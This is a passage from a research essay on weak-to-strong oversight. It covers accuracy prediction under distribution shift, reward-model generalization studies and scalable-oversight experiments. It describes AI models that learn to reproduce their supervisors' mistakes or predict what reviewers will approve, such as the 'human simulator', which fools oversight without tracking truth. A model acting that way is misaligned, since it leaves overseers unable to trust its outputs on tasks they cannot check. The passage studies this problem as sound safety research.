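Clean labels come from tasks that people can check, but weak-to-strong oversight is meant for tasks that they can't. A student might be accurate on short programs, where reviewers find nearly every bug, but repeat the reviewers' mistakes on long ones. The human simulator in the vault example is the extreme case, because no number of clean labels from cases that people can judge would distinguish it from the direct translator.

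An assumption about views could be useful because it might hold both on tasks with labels and on tasks without them. If a developer had good reason to think the student couldn't predict its supervisor's mistakes on any program, long or short, the guarantee would cover programs that nobody can check. But the developer would still have to assume that the dependence between errors stays the same as tasks get harder, which is itself an assumption about tasks without labels.

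Some methods predict accuracy on new data directly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use labelled data to choose a confidence threshold, then take the share of new examples above it as the predicted accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of checkable tasks and its confidence exceeds 0.9 on 80% of them, the threshold is 0.9. If its confidence exceeds 0.9 on only 65% of the new tasks, the predicted accuracy is 65%. This method would fail on a student that confidently predicts what a reviewer would approve. Garg and colleagues note that such predictions depend on often unstated assumptions about how the new data differ from the old. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) acknowledges that such methods predict accuracy surprisingly well, but criticizes them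 because nobody can verify an individual estimate.

Existing evidence suggests that reward models don't automatically generalize in the intended way. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, across 69 such shifts. By default, the models favoured answers in the style of personas common in internet text instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Methods that read the models' internal representations transferred better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to separate instruction-following from behaviours that had accompanied it in training.

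More direct evidence could come from the kind of task that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) propose in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. In their trial, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. A weak-to-strong version would train a student on the non-specialists' labels and keep the specialists' answers for scoring. Researchers could then measure κ for real human mistakes, which they can't do in experiments with small model supervisors. The models would have to be strong enough to learn the task but not already able to do it from specialist answers in their pretraining text.

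Researchers could also plant flaws in otherwise sound work, so that they know the correct label, or wait for outcomes that reveal it, such as a crash or a security breach. But planted flaws cover only the kinds that someone thought of, and some harmful behaviour might never produce a visible outcome.

Measuring κ at several levels of difficulty would be more informative than measuring it at one. Suppose the supervisor's error rate is 30% and the weak error 32% at every level, while κ is 0.01 on easy tasks, 0.02 on moderate ones and 0.03 on the hardest that specialists can check. The student's error on the hardest tasks is then 20%, and two more increases in κ of the same size would raise it to the supervisor's 30%. If κ instead stayed at 0.01, the case for trusting the student on somewhat harder tasks would be stronger, although κ could still jump on problems that mislead the specialists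 too.
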